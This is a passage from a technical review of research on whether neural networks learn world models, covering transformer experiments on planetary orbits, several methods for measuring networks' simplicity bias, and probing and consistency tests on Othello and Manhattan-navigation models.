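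The readout still has large errors. The bins span 100 AU, so their coordinates have a standard deviation of 29 AU, and the readout is typically off by √0.14 × 29 = 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using these readouts, it appeared as four blurred clouds.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", since a network can't compute gravitational force without knowing distances. This overstates the problem, because the same transformer predicts the next position to within about half a bin. It must therefore recover accurate positions in some form, perhaps in later layers or in a form that a linear readout can't recover. They acknowledge that the map could be non-linear. Their R² also weights every bin equally, including those that planets rarely visit.

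The poor map better explains why the model failed to extend force labels to neighbouring points. If two adjacent bins have unrelated embeddings, fine-tuning on a label at one may do little to improve the prediction at the other.

In smaller experiments with sine waves, using fewer bins improved the map. Liu and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variation as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

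where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins cuts the unexplained share by a factor of 2.5, and doubling the data cuts it by a factor of 2.2. With 7,000 bins, however, the gains from extra data slowed well before 100 million tokens, so collecting more data is an expensive way to repair the map.

A network can avoid the problem by taking the coordinates as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network generates an orbit from its own predictions, small errors accumulate, and the planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Bins limit these errors by forcing each prediction back onto a fixed grid. To make the continuous version more stable, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network had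 to predict accurately from an imperfect history. Continuous inputs could still lose to bins on large datasets without noise, as in the original study, but they beat bins at every dataset size when a suitable amount was added.

Improving the predictions still didn't lead the network to learn forces. Liu and colleagues then varied the context, the number of past positions that the network can use, and used linear probes to look for the force and the geometry of the ellipse, including its length, its width and a vector along its long axis. The table gives the best R² in any layer.

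| Context | Force | Ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

They describe the short-context network as Newtonian and the long-context network as Keplerian. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions, which they attribute to its greater robustness to noise.

### When two positions are enough

The short context works because of a property of the data. Suppose a planet at position r has velocity v and acceleration a, and the observations are a time h apart. For small h,

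next = r + hv + ½h²a + …

previous = r − hv + ½h²a − …

Adding the two equations removes the velocity, which gives

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × h².

The remaining error is of order h⁴. By Newton's law, the acceleration is −GM r/|r|³, where M is the mass of the star. If GM is known, the current position gives the acceleration, so two positions determine the next one.

Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 for every orbit and used a time step of 0.2. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with the planet now at (1, 0) and previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). The acceleration is (−1, 0), so the formula predicts

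2 × (1, 0) − (0.9801, −0.1987) + 0.04 × (−1, 0) = (0.9799, 0.1987).

The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

If the star's mass can vary, two positions are no longer enough to predict the next one. With GM = 2, the same two positions lead to (0.9399, 0.1987), and a network with a context of two can't distinguish the two cases. A third position would be enough in principle, because three consecutive positions give the acceleration, which together with the distance from the star gives GM.

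In the original data the star's mass varies, and a third position often wouldn't help. For a planet 20 AU from a star like the sun, observed weekly, the term acceleration × h² is about 0.00004 AU. That is roughly 400 times smaller than a bin, so three tokens contain almost no information about the acceleration. A planet at 0.3 AU, observed every six months, completes three orbits between observations, so the formula for short steps doesn't apply. For many of these systems the network needs a long context to predict well, and cutting the context to two or three positions would not make the original transformer Newtonian.

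The formula also makes the probe result of 0.999 less surprising. Rearranged, it says that

acceleration = (next − 2 × current + previous)/h².

If a network predicts the next position accurately, and its activations contain the previous, current and next positions in linear form, a linear probe can obtain the force by adding and subtracting them. It can do this whether or not the network uses force to make its prediction. With GM fixed, the force per unit of planet mass depends only on the planet's current position.

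Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes reveal only implicit knowledge and require the investigator to know what to look for. They didn't fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so their results don't show whether the Newtonian network would use force to extrapolate. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning both networks on small datasets with labels based on either force or the shape of the ellipse. If the networks' names are accurate, the Newtonian network should do better with the force labels and the Keplerian one with the ellipse labels. Untrained networks with the same contexts would serve as controls, since smooth inputs alone may make either kind of label easier to extend.

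### Learning forces from 25 labels

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the original. They kept the 7,000 bins and the long context and used a transformer of about the same size, but pretrained it on only 100,000 single-planet orbits. They then tested whether changes to pretraining helped it learn forces.

One change was to use relative coordinates, so the network predicts changes in the planet's position relative to its star. Another was to add a temporal training signal. A small extra network uses the transformer's activations for a planet at one moment, along with the planet's next displacement, to predict the activations at the next moment. Its errors count towards the training loss, which encourages the transformer's internal description of a planet to change predictably as the planet moves. The extra network is not used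 for forecasting.

For the force test, Christou and colleagues used 16 orbits, from eight planets at two observation intervals each. They fine-tuned the whole transformer for 1,000 steps on 25 force labels per orbit, used another 50 to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 424. The score is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

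| Pretraining | Original orbits | Eccentricity 0.45 | Star twice as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Relative coordinates | 0.373 | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| Relative coordinates and temporal signal | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.413 |

The last two columns show how the networks did on altered orbits without further fine-tuning. Most of the improvement comes from the temporal signal. The full combination beat plain pretraining on 13 of the 16 original orbits, but all these results come from one pretraining seed.

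A constant error of 57° would give a score of 0.544. That is a large error for a quantity that requires no mechanics, since the force points from the planet to the star. The pretraining may partly explain it, because the test stars had one or two solar masses, about 100 to 200 times as much as the heaviest star in the pretraining data. The test planets therefore moved much faster than any pretraining planet at the same distance.

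The scores should also be compared with a baseline above zero. At the shorter interval, the observations span 9.4 years, during which Neptune travels only about 21° around the sun. The best fixed arrow would score 0.99 on that orbit. Across the 16 orbits, assuming they are circular and have the planets' real periods, the best fixed arrow for each would score about 0.21 on average. The plain network's 0.337 is not far above that, but 0.544 is harder to explain this way. Christou and colleagues found a similar effect in a separate control with different networks, where replacing a set of force predictions on one selected orbit with their average raised the cosine from 0.373 to 0.388.

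The evidence for better force learning is limited to the direction of the forces, because their predicted sizes did not clearly improve. With all orbits pooled, the squared vector error rose from 0.447 with plain pretraining to 0.664 with the full combination, on a scale where predicting no force scores 1. When each orbit was scored separately and the results were averaged, the error fell from 112 to 20, which is still far worse than predicting no force. The pooled figure mainly reflects orbits with large forces, and the average is sensitive to orbits with very small ones.

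The appendix repeats the force test with five pretraining seeds, but only for plain pretraining and a version that also trains the model to predict the planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. The extra objective improved forecasts for all five seeds and cut the mean squared position error from 0.860 to 0.137 AU², but it didn't improve the force results. The mean cosine went from 0.294 to 0.289, and the pooled vector error rose from 0.380 to 0.461.

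The angular-momentum version led by 0.363 to 0.337 with the seed used in the main force test, but that lead disappeared over five seeds. The temporal signal's lead is much larger, so it is more likely to hold up over more seeds, though one seed is not enough to estimate its size.

Christou and colleagues also tried to read acceleration from frozen networks with a linear probe. The probe's error was between 0.987 and 0.994 for the four versions they tested, where 1 again means no better than predicting zero. The version with relative coordinates and the temporal signal had an error of 0.994, although it learned force directions best after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect, and the difference shows how much such results depend on the inputs and the variety of the masses.

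### Transformer, tokens or objective?

The original failure has three possible causes. Transformers may be badly suited to learning mechanics, the bins may hide the geometry, or a network may be able to predict the next position without learning forces.

Liu and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of the first explanation, since their transformers can encode forces accurately when the data are simple enough. But a transformer limited to two positions is not typical, and the limit itself builds in a good deal of physics. Vafa and colleagues make a related point about Lemos and colleagues (2023), who recovered Newton's law of gravitation with a graph neural network after building his laws of motion into its architecture. Running the orbital test on recurrent and state-space models, as in the Othello experiments, would show whether transformers are unusual.

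The bins probably explain some of the failure. They make it harder for a network to treat nearby positions alike, which was all that the test on our solar system required. They can't explain all of it, because when Liu and colleagues removed the bins and kept a long context, their network encoded ellipses better than forces. The gain from the temporal signal also suggests that a network can improve even with the bins.

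The training objective best explains why the networks did not need to learn forces. All three studies pretrained on orbits that are exact ellipses, apart from rounding. Vafa and colleagues generated theirs by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. A network that fits the ellipse perfectly will predict every future position perfectly, so learning forces would not lower its training loss. The Keplerian network's better forecasts suggest that the objective can actively favour fitting ellipses. The angular-momentum results are also consistent with this explanation, because much better forecasts brought no improvement in learning forces.

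The objective can explain why a network doesn't learn the law of gravitation, but not why a network given a few labels fails to generalize to neighbouring points. Even a network that fitted ellipses perfectly would have to represent the planet's position, which is enough to give the direction of the force. The bins or the fine-tuning procedure are more likely causes of the failure to generalize.

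More varied training data might not be enough for networks to learn transferable physics. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five architectures on simulated fluids, waves and chemical reactions. When the time scale was outside the training range, errors in the hardest cases rose to seven to eight times their usual level. In 37.5% of the combinations of architecture and equation, the pretrained network was less accurate than a network of the same size without pretraining.

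An experiment on orbits could test whether the training objective or the input format keeps networks from learning the force law. Researchers would pretrain some networks on isolated planets and others on bodies that pull on each other strongly enough that no fixed ellipse fits their paths. Within each group, some networks would receive binned coordinates and others continuous ones, and the star's mass would vary throughout. The researchers would then fine-tune all the networks on the same few force labels. If only the networks trained on interacting bodies learned the law, the objective would be the main obstacle. If continuous coordinates helped both groups equally, the main obstacle would be the binning.

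## Measuring bias without naming a rule first

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a structure that someone has proposed. If a network scores badly, the investigator still doesn't know what it is biased toward instead. Three other approaches start without a rule or a set of states. Researchers can search for functions that are easy for a learner, count the functions that networks with random weights compute, or estimate how many bits of bias a task requires.

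### Searching for easy functions

An experimenter usually picks a function and measures how well a learner generalises it. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, train a second network, the *meta-learner*, to find a function that the learner generalises well from about 30 examples. Many functions fit 30 examples, so if the learner recovers this one, it must favour it over the others. Each round of training has six steps:

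1. Draw inputs at random from a fixed distribution.
2. Label them with the meta-learner.
3. Split them into a training set and a test set.
4. Train a fresh copy of the learner on the training set.
5. Add up the squared differences between the learner's predictions and the meta-learner's labels on the test set. This is the generalisation error.
6. Adjust the meta-learner's weights to reduce this error.

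Changing a label also changes what the learner learns, so the last step has to backpropagate through the learner's whole training run. If the loss were only this error, the meta-learner would give every input the same label, since a constant is the easiest function to generalise. A second term in the loss penalises labels that aren't spread evenly between −1 and 1. To find more functions, the researchers train more meta-learners and penalise each one for overlap with the earlier ones.

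The first tests used learners whose biases were already known. For ridge regression (a form of linear regression) on points around a circle, the first two meta-learners found linear functions. Two coordinates allow only two independent linear functions, and the third meta-learner found a function that the learner generalised badly. For kernel regression on the surface of a sphere, theory predicts a preference for slowly varying functions. The first three functions overlapped 96% with the slowest-varying kind, and the next three overlapped 91% with the next slowest.

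The method also worked on learners that theory doesn't cover. A small ReLU network and a spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses as neurons do, were both biased toward smooth functions. With a convolutional learner and images of handwritten 0s and 1s, the meta-learner separated the two digits with 99% consistency without being given the true labels.

The most detailed application is to the mushroom body, the circuit that fruit flies use to learn which smells are good or bad. The model has five inputs and a large hidden layer, and each hidden unit connects to two inputs. With random connections, the easiest function depended on a single input. When one input had extra connections, the easiest function depended on that input. Maps of fly brains show groups of inputs that tend to connect to the same hidden cells. In the model, this grouping made the learner generalise from one member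 of a group to the others, but only if all the connections from the inputs were positive. An earlier study of the same wiring used a hand-picked set of tasks, which could have left out the relevant one.

The search takes a lot of compute because every adjustment to the meta-learner requires retraining the learner. It also produces another neural network, which may be hard to describe in words when the inputs have many dimensions. If the learner is non-linear, we can't infer how well it generalises combinations of functions just from knowing which functions are easy for it.

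If the experimenter can't compute gradients through the learner, an evolutionary search can use the generalisation errors alone. Dorrell and colleagues suggest this for experiments on live animals. In their test on kernel regression, the search missed one of the three slowest-varying functions.

### Counting the functions of random networks

Each setting of a network's weights produces one function, and many different settings can produce the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the mapping from weights to functions the *parameter-function map*. They study it by repeatedly drawing random weights, without any training, and counting how often each function appears.

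A single unit with three binary inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights have sizes 1, 2 and 4, and a coin toss determines the sign of each.

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | How many |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2, −4 | none | 0 |
| 1, −2, −4 | 100 | 1 |
| −1, 2, −4 | 010, 110 | 2 |
| 1, 2, −4 | 010, 100, 110 | 3 |
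| −1, −2, 4 | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 4 |
| 1, −2, 4 | 001, 011, 100, 101, 111 | 5 |
| −1, 2, 4 | 001, 010, 011, 101, 110, 111 | 6 |
| 1, 2, 4 | all except 000 | 7 |

Every number from 0 to 7 appears once. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens whatever the sizes of the weights, so each number has probability 1/8 as long as the signs are random. The constant 0 is the only function with no 1s, so it comes up in an eighth of all draws. If all 256 functions were equally likely, it would come up once in 256.

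We can turn random drawing into a learner by keeping only the draws that fit a dataset. Suppose the inputs 000, 001 and 010 all have label 0. Of the 256 functions, 32 fit. The unit fits if its second and third weights are negative, which happens in a quarter of draws. In half of those, the first weight is also negative and the unit computes the constant 0. This learner returns the constant half the time, compared with 1/32 of the time for a learner that chooses each of the 32 functions with equal probability.

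Valle Pérez and colleagues did the count for a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, so if all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost never produce the same one twice. Instead, the function in rank r had a probability of about 1/(89r), which means that the most common one made up about 1% of draws. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could shorten their lists of outputs. The results fit an upper limit of the form

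P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants for the network. The theory behind this formula describes the form that a bias would take but doesn't prove that a network has one, so the evidence for the bias comes from the counts.

### Do trained networks match the count?

Counting is informative about trained networks only if training selects functions in roughly the same proportions as random draws of weights that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training the same network up to a million times from different starting weights. In the main experiment, the network learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers treated its predictions on 100 test images as its function, which allows about 10³⁰ possibilities. Random draws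 almost never fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the random-draw probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes the behaviour of extremely wide random networks.

The two methods agreed closely. The 913 functions they had in common made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random sample. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the parameter-function map and that the optimiser makes a smaller difference.

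High accuracy explains part of this agreement. The networks made fewer than two mistakes on average, and only 5,051 of the 10³⁰ functions make two or fewer. Some images were also much harder than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will produce similar lists of functions. The agreement is still evidence of a shared bias, but the dataset was large enough that the methods could not disagree much.

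The match is much worse for small datasets. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared random weights with gradient descent on 30, 300 and 600 images, using networks in which each weight is 1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings have each level of accuracy, using a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids levels it has visited often. These are their basic network's test accuracies on handwritten digits from 0 to 9, after fitting the training images perfectly.

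| Training images | Random weights | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues use the shrinking accuracy gap between random and trained weights to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 images, had found that random weights generalise worse than trained ones, while Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang had found the two comparable in many larger experiments. But the gap in percentage points shrinks partly because both accuracies are approaching 100%. Random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 digits and 2.2 times as many with 600. For pictures of clothing, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

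The optimiser matters a great deal when data are scarce, and the inductive bias probe typically uses only 100 examples, so counting random networks can't replace training on the small datasets themselves. Counting is also slow. The random walks for 300 and 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours each.

### Sensitivity in transformers and LSTMs

Longer inputs have too many possible functions to count one by one, but an investigator can still measure a property of each function. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses *sensitivity*, the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. A constant function has sensitivity 0. A function that copies the first of three bits has sensitivity 1/3, and parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, has sensitivity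 1. A function picked at random usually has sensitivity near 1/2.

With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, random transformers had much lower sensitivity than random LSTMs. The difference was smaller with the usual initial weights. The transformers also learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs when both were trained to fit 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. These labels contain no pattern, so the learned functions reflect only the networks' biases.

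The researchers therefore compared two parity tasks, each with 30,000 training examples. When the label was the parity of four of the 40 bits, which has a sensitivity of only 0.1, transformers generalised well, even with up to 20% of the training labels flipped. LSTMs fitted the training set perfectly but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. When the label was the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised easily and transformers struggled.

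The second task resembles the line-walking experiments, where the transformer also did worse than the LSTM. Changing any one move shifts every later position, so a label assigned to the final position by coin toss is a sensitive function of the moves. A preference for insensitive functions could therefore partly explain the transformer's low scores, although nobody has tested this.

Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that low sensitivity explains the transformers' success on sparse parity. With only 1,000 examples, their transformers overfitted in every run. The two architectures did about equally well on similar tasks with strings of varying length, and transformers didn't consistently learn less sensitive functions on real film reviews.

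### What the preference for simplicity depends on

Changing only the starting weights can weaken a network's preference for simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, used a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs and tanh units, which squash their output into the range −1 to 1. They varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8, trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with large starting weights generalised much worse than those with small ones, but all of them did badly when it was very complex. With ReLU units, the size of the starting weights barely changed the bias.

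Even when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. The network still usually learned something more complex than the target, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about 1,000 times as many at 20 bits as at 10. For the two groups to be equally likely overall, each function at 20 bits has to be about 1,000 times less likely than each one at 10. The network with small starting weights came close to this balance. With large starting weights, the probability of each function fell too slowly as complexity increased to offset the growing number of functions.

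The effect of depth depends on the activation function. *Neural Redshift* found that random ReLU networks stay simple as they get deeper or their weights get larger, while some other activations produce much more complex functions. For very wide ReLU networks, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2019 that extra layers strengthen the bias towards functions that give most inputs the same output.

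Whether the preference helps depends on the data. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that transformers' preference for low sensitivity makes them worse at learning Boolean functions when the inputs are noisy. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) gives other cases where a simplicity bias hurts performance, such as representing sharp edges in an image, and trains activation functions to suit particular tasks. These results fit Goldblum and colleagues' argument that a simplicity bias is useful because so much real data is simple.

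### How many bits of bias a task needs

A task needs a strong bias if few of the functions that fit its training data also generalise. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, define the required bias as

I = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε, given that the hypothesis fits the training data),

where ε is the error the investigator will accept. A hypothesis is a candidate function, drawn at random from a large set called the hypothesis space. If one in 1,024 fitting hypotheses generalises, the task needs 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If half of them do, it needs one bit.

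The answer depends on the hypothesis space. In the three-bit example, the three given labels are 0 and the target is the constant 0. If all 256 functions are equally likely, one in 32 of those that fit the labels is the target, so the task needs 5 bits. If the hypotheses are drawn from the single unit with random weights, half of those that fit are the target, so the task needs 1 bit. Choosing that unit supplies the other 4 bits.

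Boopathy and colleagues wanted a space broad enough to include any reasonable model, so they allowed all functions up to a certain frequency. The number of dimensions of this space grows exponentially with the number of ways the inputs can vary, so their estimates were huge. They were about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 10¹⁴⁵ for Omniglot, where a model must recognise handwritten characters from one example each. These estimates come from an upper bound and several approximations.

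*Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* replaces the bound with sampling. It draws hypotheses fitted to the training data, fits a curve to their test errors and uses it to estimate how rare a low error is. It does this for two hypothesis spaces, one based on a kernel method and one made up of trained nine-layer networks.

| Task | Bits, kernel space | Bits, network space |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
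| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The lower figures for networks suggest that neural networks already have much of the bias that the first three tasks need. The gap is proportionally much smaller on Omniglot. That task requires comparing a new character with the examples, and an ordinary network has no built-in tendency to do this.

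The network figures come from only 100 trained networks. An estimate of 37.6 bits means that about one network in 200 billion would reach the target error, and 1,925.6 bits means one in 10⁵⁸⁰. A sample of 100 can't confirm that the curve is right so far from the data, so the order of the tasks is more trustworthy than the bit estimates.

### What each method could add for a pretrained model

The learner described earlier that prefers parities of certain bits shows how the methods differ. The inductive bias probe would find that the learner doesn't follow the proposed states. A search for easy functions could return one of the parities, and a count could show that the learner returns 16 functions far more often than the rest. A calculation in bits would show how much such a bias helps on a given task, but not that the bias involves parities.

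The searches and counts described above all used fairly small networks that started from random weights. Boopathy and colleagues did include a large pretrained image model, ViT-H/14, and estimated its inductive bias at 2.46 × 10⁴¹ bits on ImageNet, compared with 2.06 × 10⁴¹ for a linear classifier. But their calculation uses only a model's test error, so two models with equal error get the same score even if they generalise differently.

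Counting would have to be adapted for a pretrained network, because drawing new weights discards the pretraining. An investigator could instead fine-tune the network on one small dataset with several hundred random seeds and count how often each pattern of predictions on ten held-out inputs occurs. Binary labels allow only 1,024 patterns, so the common ones would be easy to identify. The investigator could then use description length to measure how strongly the network is biased toward one pattern over another.

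A search for easy functions would also work with fine-tuning, but the simplest way to compute gradients through 100 steps of fine-tuning is to store the weights at every step. For the 109-million-parameter orbit transformer, the stored weights alone would take about 44 gigabytes. An evolutionary search would need less memory but many more fine-tuning runs.

For the line walker, the meta-learner would label sequences of moves, and the investigator would check whether the labels depend only on the final position. If they depended on something else, such as the last few moves, that would suggest a new set of states to test with the inductive bias probe on fresh datasets. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) studies theoretically whether a bias towards low-complexity functions can lead a network to learn a world model.

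Such a search would still depend on the investigator's choice of meta-learner, because it finds only functions that the meta-learner can learn. Dorrell and colleagues used a slightly larger version of the learner as the meta-learner. If a transformer were the meta-learner for another network, the search could miss the parity of 40 bits, even if that network learned it easily.

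## Judging whether a score shows a world model

People who say that a network has a world model may be making any of three claims:

- A decoder can read the state from the network's activations.
- The network's outputs are what they would be if it tracked the state.
- The state guides how the network learns new tasks.

Claims about a network's activations, its outputs and how it learns new tasks each need different evidence. For activations, a decoder has to recover the state more accurately than simple facts about the input would allow. The outputs have to agree with the true rules over long continuations and on unusual inputs as well as typical ones. For new tasks, the functions the network learns from a few examples have to track the state, which the inductive bias probe measures.

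A network can do well on the inductive bias probe but predict next tokens poorly, or the reverse. The probe replaces the layer that predicts next tokens with a new one. Scrambling the old layer's weights beforehand would make the network constantly predict illegal moves but wouldn't change its R-IB or D-IB, provided no other part of the network shares those weights. The orbital transformer is closer to the opposite case, since it forecast positions accurately but generalized poorly from force labels.

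### Reading the board from activations

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of legal Othello moves without showing it a board. They trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. On synthetic games, non-linear probes were right 88% to 98% of the time and linear probes 76% to 79%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes did much better when they predicted whether each square held a piece of the player about to move, an opponent's piece or no piece.

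The labels matter because a linear probe can only add up its inputs with fixed weights. If an own disc is +1 and an opponent's disc is −1, and the turn is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, then the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers. For example, an own disc with white to move gives −1, a white disc. The probe can't form this product, even if the activations contain both factors.

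The two sets of labels carry the same information, because the number of discs determines whose turn it is unless a player has had to pass. Vafa and colleagues therefore count linear probes' sensitivity to the choice of labels as a weakness. R-IB and D-IB depend only on whether two inputs share a state, so renaming the states doesn't change either score.

High accuracy can also come from the input rather than from anything the network has computed. *How High Is 0.6?* compares each score with a *floor*, the accuracy of a decoder given only a simple summary of the input, and a *ceiling*, the best accuracy possible from the full input. For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. The decoder for the strictest floor uses who placed each disc and how long ago, but does not compute flips. The last column below is (accuracy − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

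| Labels | Decoder | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | None |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Own, opponent's, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 92% |

Placement alone explains the linear result for black and white, but the score of 0.986 requires information about flips or something that closely tracks them. A summary that roughly estimated flips would raise the floor and shrink the 92%, but it wouldn't remove that requirement.

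The same check weakens a well-known result about language models. For places in New York City, letter patterns in the name predict the coordinates with an R² of 0.33. Published linear probes on two Llama-2 models reached 0.22 and 0.36, so these scores don't show that the models have a map of the city.

Ceilings matter when the input doesn't determine the state. In one of the paper's experiments, the ceiling on R² for a hidden quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47 on a new kind of data. The network's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share of the gap recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² doesn't show that the network failed. In the original orbital data, the ceiling for a planet's mass is close to zero, so a failed linear probe for mass would not count against the transformer.

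The Othello finding extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

### Does the network use what a decoder can read?

Researchers test for a world model by changing a network's activations and watching its outputs. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations to represent a different board, and its predicted moves changed to match. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding a vector to the activations.

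*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) repeated the experiment on transformers that had each learned two games. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another it removes the trapped discs from the board. To change a square, the researchers multiplied the weights of its linear probe by five and added them to the activations in all eight layers. They then checked the network's list of likely moves against the altered board and counted the errors. Weights from a linear probe trained on one game worked nearly as well on the other.

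This is good evidence that the board features affect the moves. It is less precise about which features the network uses, because the weights for standard Othello and for the disc-removing game could each steer both games, even though their average cosine similarity was only about 0.67. The experiment also tests only the original task of predicting moves, so it doesn't show whether the network would use the board to learn something else.

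A network can also carry information that its next output doesn't need. Rofin and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. Knowing that the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the random half, but the network has to record it to predict the second half. When they blocked the training signal that runs from later predictions back to earlier activations, two-layer transformers couldn't learn the task.

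This delayed signal is one of the two reasons, described earlier, that Othello networks encode squares with no effect on the next move. So when a square can be read from a network, the network may encode it only because it matters for a later move.

Legality is readable too. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes on Othello-GPT could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell three kinds of violation apart:

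- playing on an occupied square
- playing where the disc traps nothing
- playing out of turn

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It compares how far the activations shift from move to move before and after a given point in the game. An illegal move got a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and colleagues didn't change the activations, so they didn't test whether the network relies on this information when it chooses a move.

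### Do sequences that reach the same state allow the same continuations?

Tests of outputs don't need access to the activations. The simplest one checks whether the predicted next move is legal, but *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a high score on this test can be weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a model that picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states, despite having no information about the board.

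Longer continuations are more revealing. On the five-position line, positions 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, but two steps left are legal from 3 and illegal from 2. The 2024 tests use this idea in two ways:

- *Compression* takes two sequences that reach the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* takes two sequences that reach different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model also separates. Precision is the share of the model's own separations that are correct.

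A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, 0.01 in the main results.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The state is the current intersection and the destination. The last column gives results when a random legal turn replaced the model's choice 10% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid trips with detours |
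|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two transformers show that a model can give inconsistent outputs even when a probe can read the state from it. A linear probe identified the right intersection more than 90% of the time, but the transformers rarely gave consistent outputs for two routes to the same state, and a few detours made most trips fail.

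The random-walk transformer is a less clear case. It failed to match the continuations for half of the states, yet 74% of its trips were still valid when detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Some of its compression errors may come from small differences in probability around the threshold, which would matter little in practice.

The same tests gave different results for the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. Both networks did well on legal moves, and the board could be decoded well from both. The network trained on championship games failed to treat most pairs of openings that reach the same board as equivalent, and its play failed as soon as detours began. The network trained on synthetic games passed the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly after detours. For this second network, there is evidence that the board can be decoded and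 that its outputs are consistent with that board.

### Looking for a sequence that breaks the model

The 2024 scores depend on the probability threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid this in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* by testing only whether a model is *sound*, meaning that it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence. One counterexample disproves soundness, so they built an adversary to search for one.

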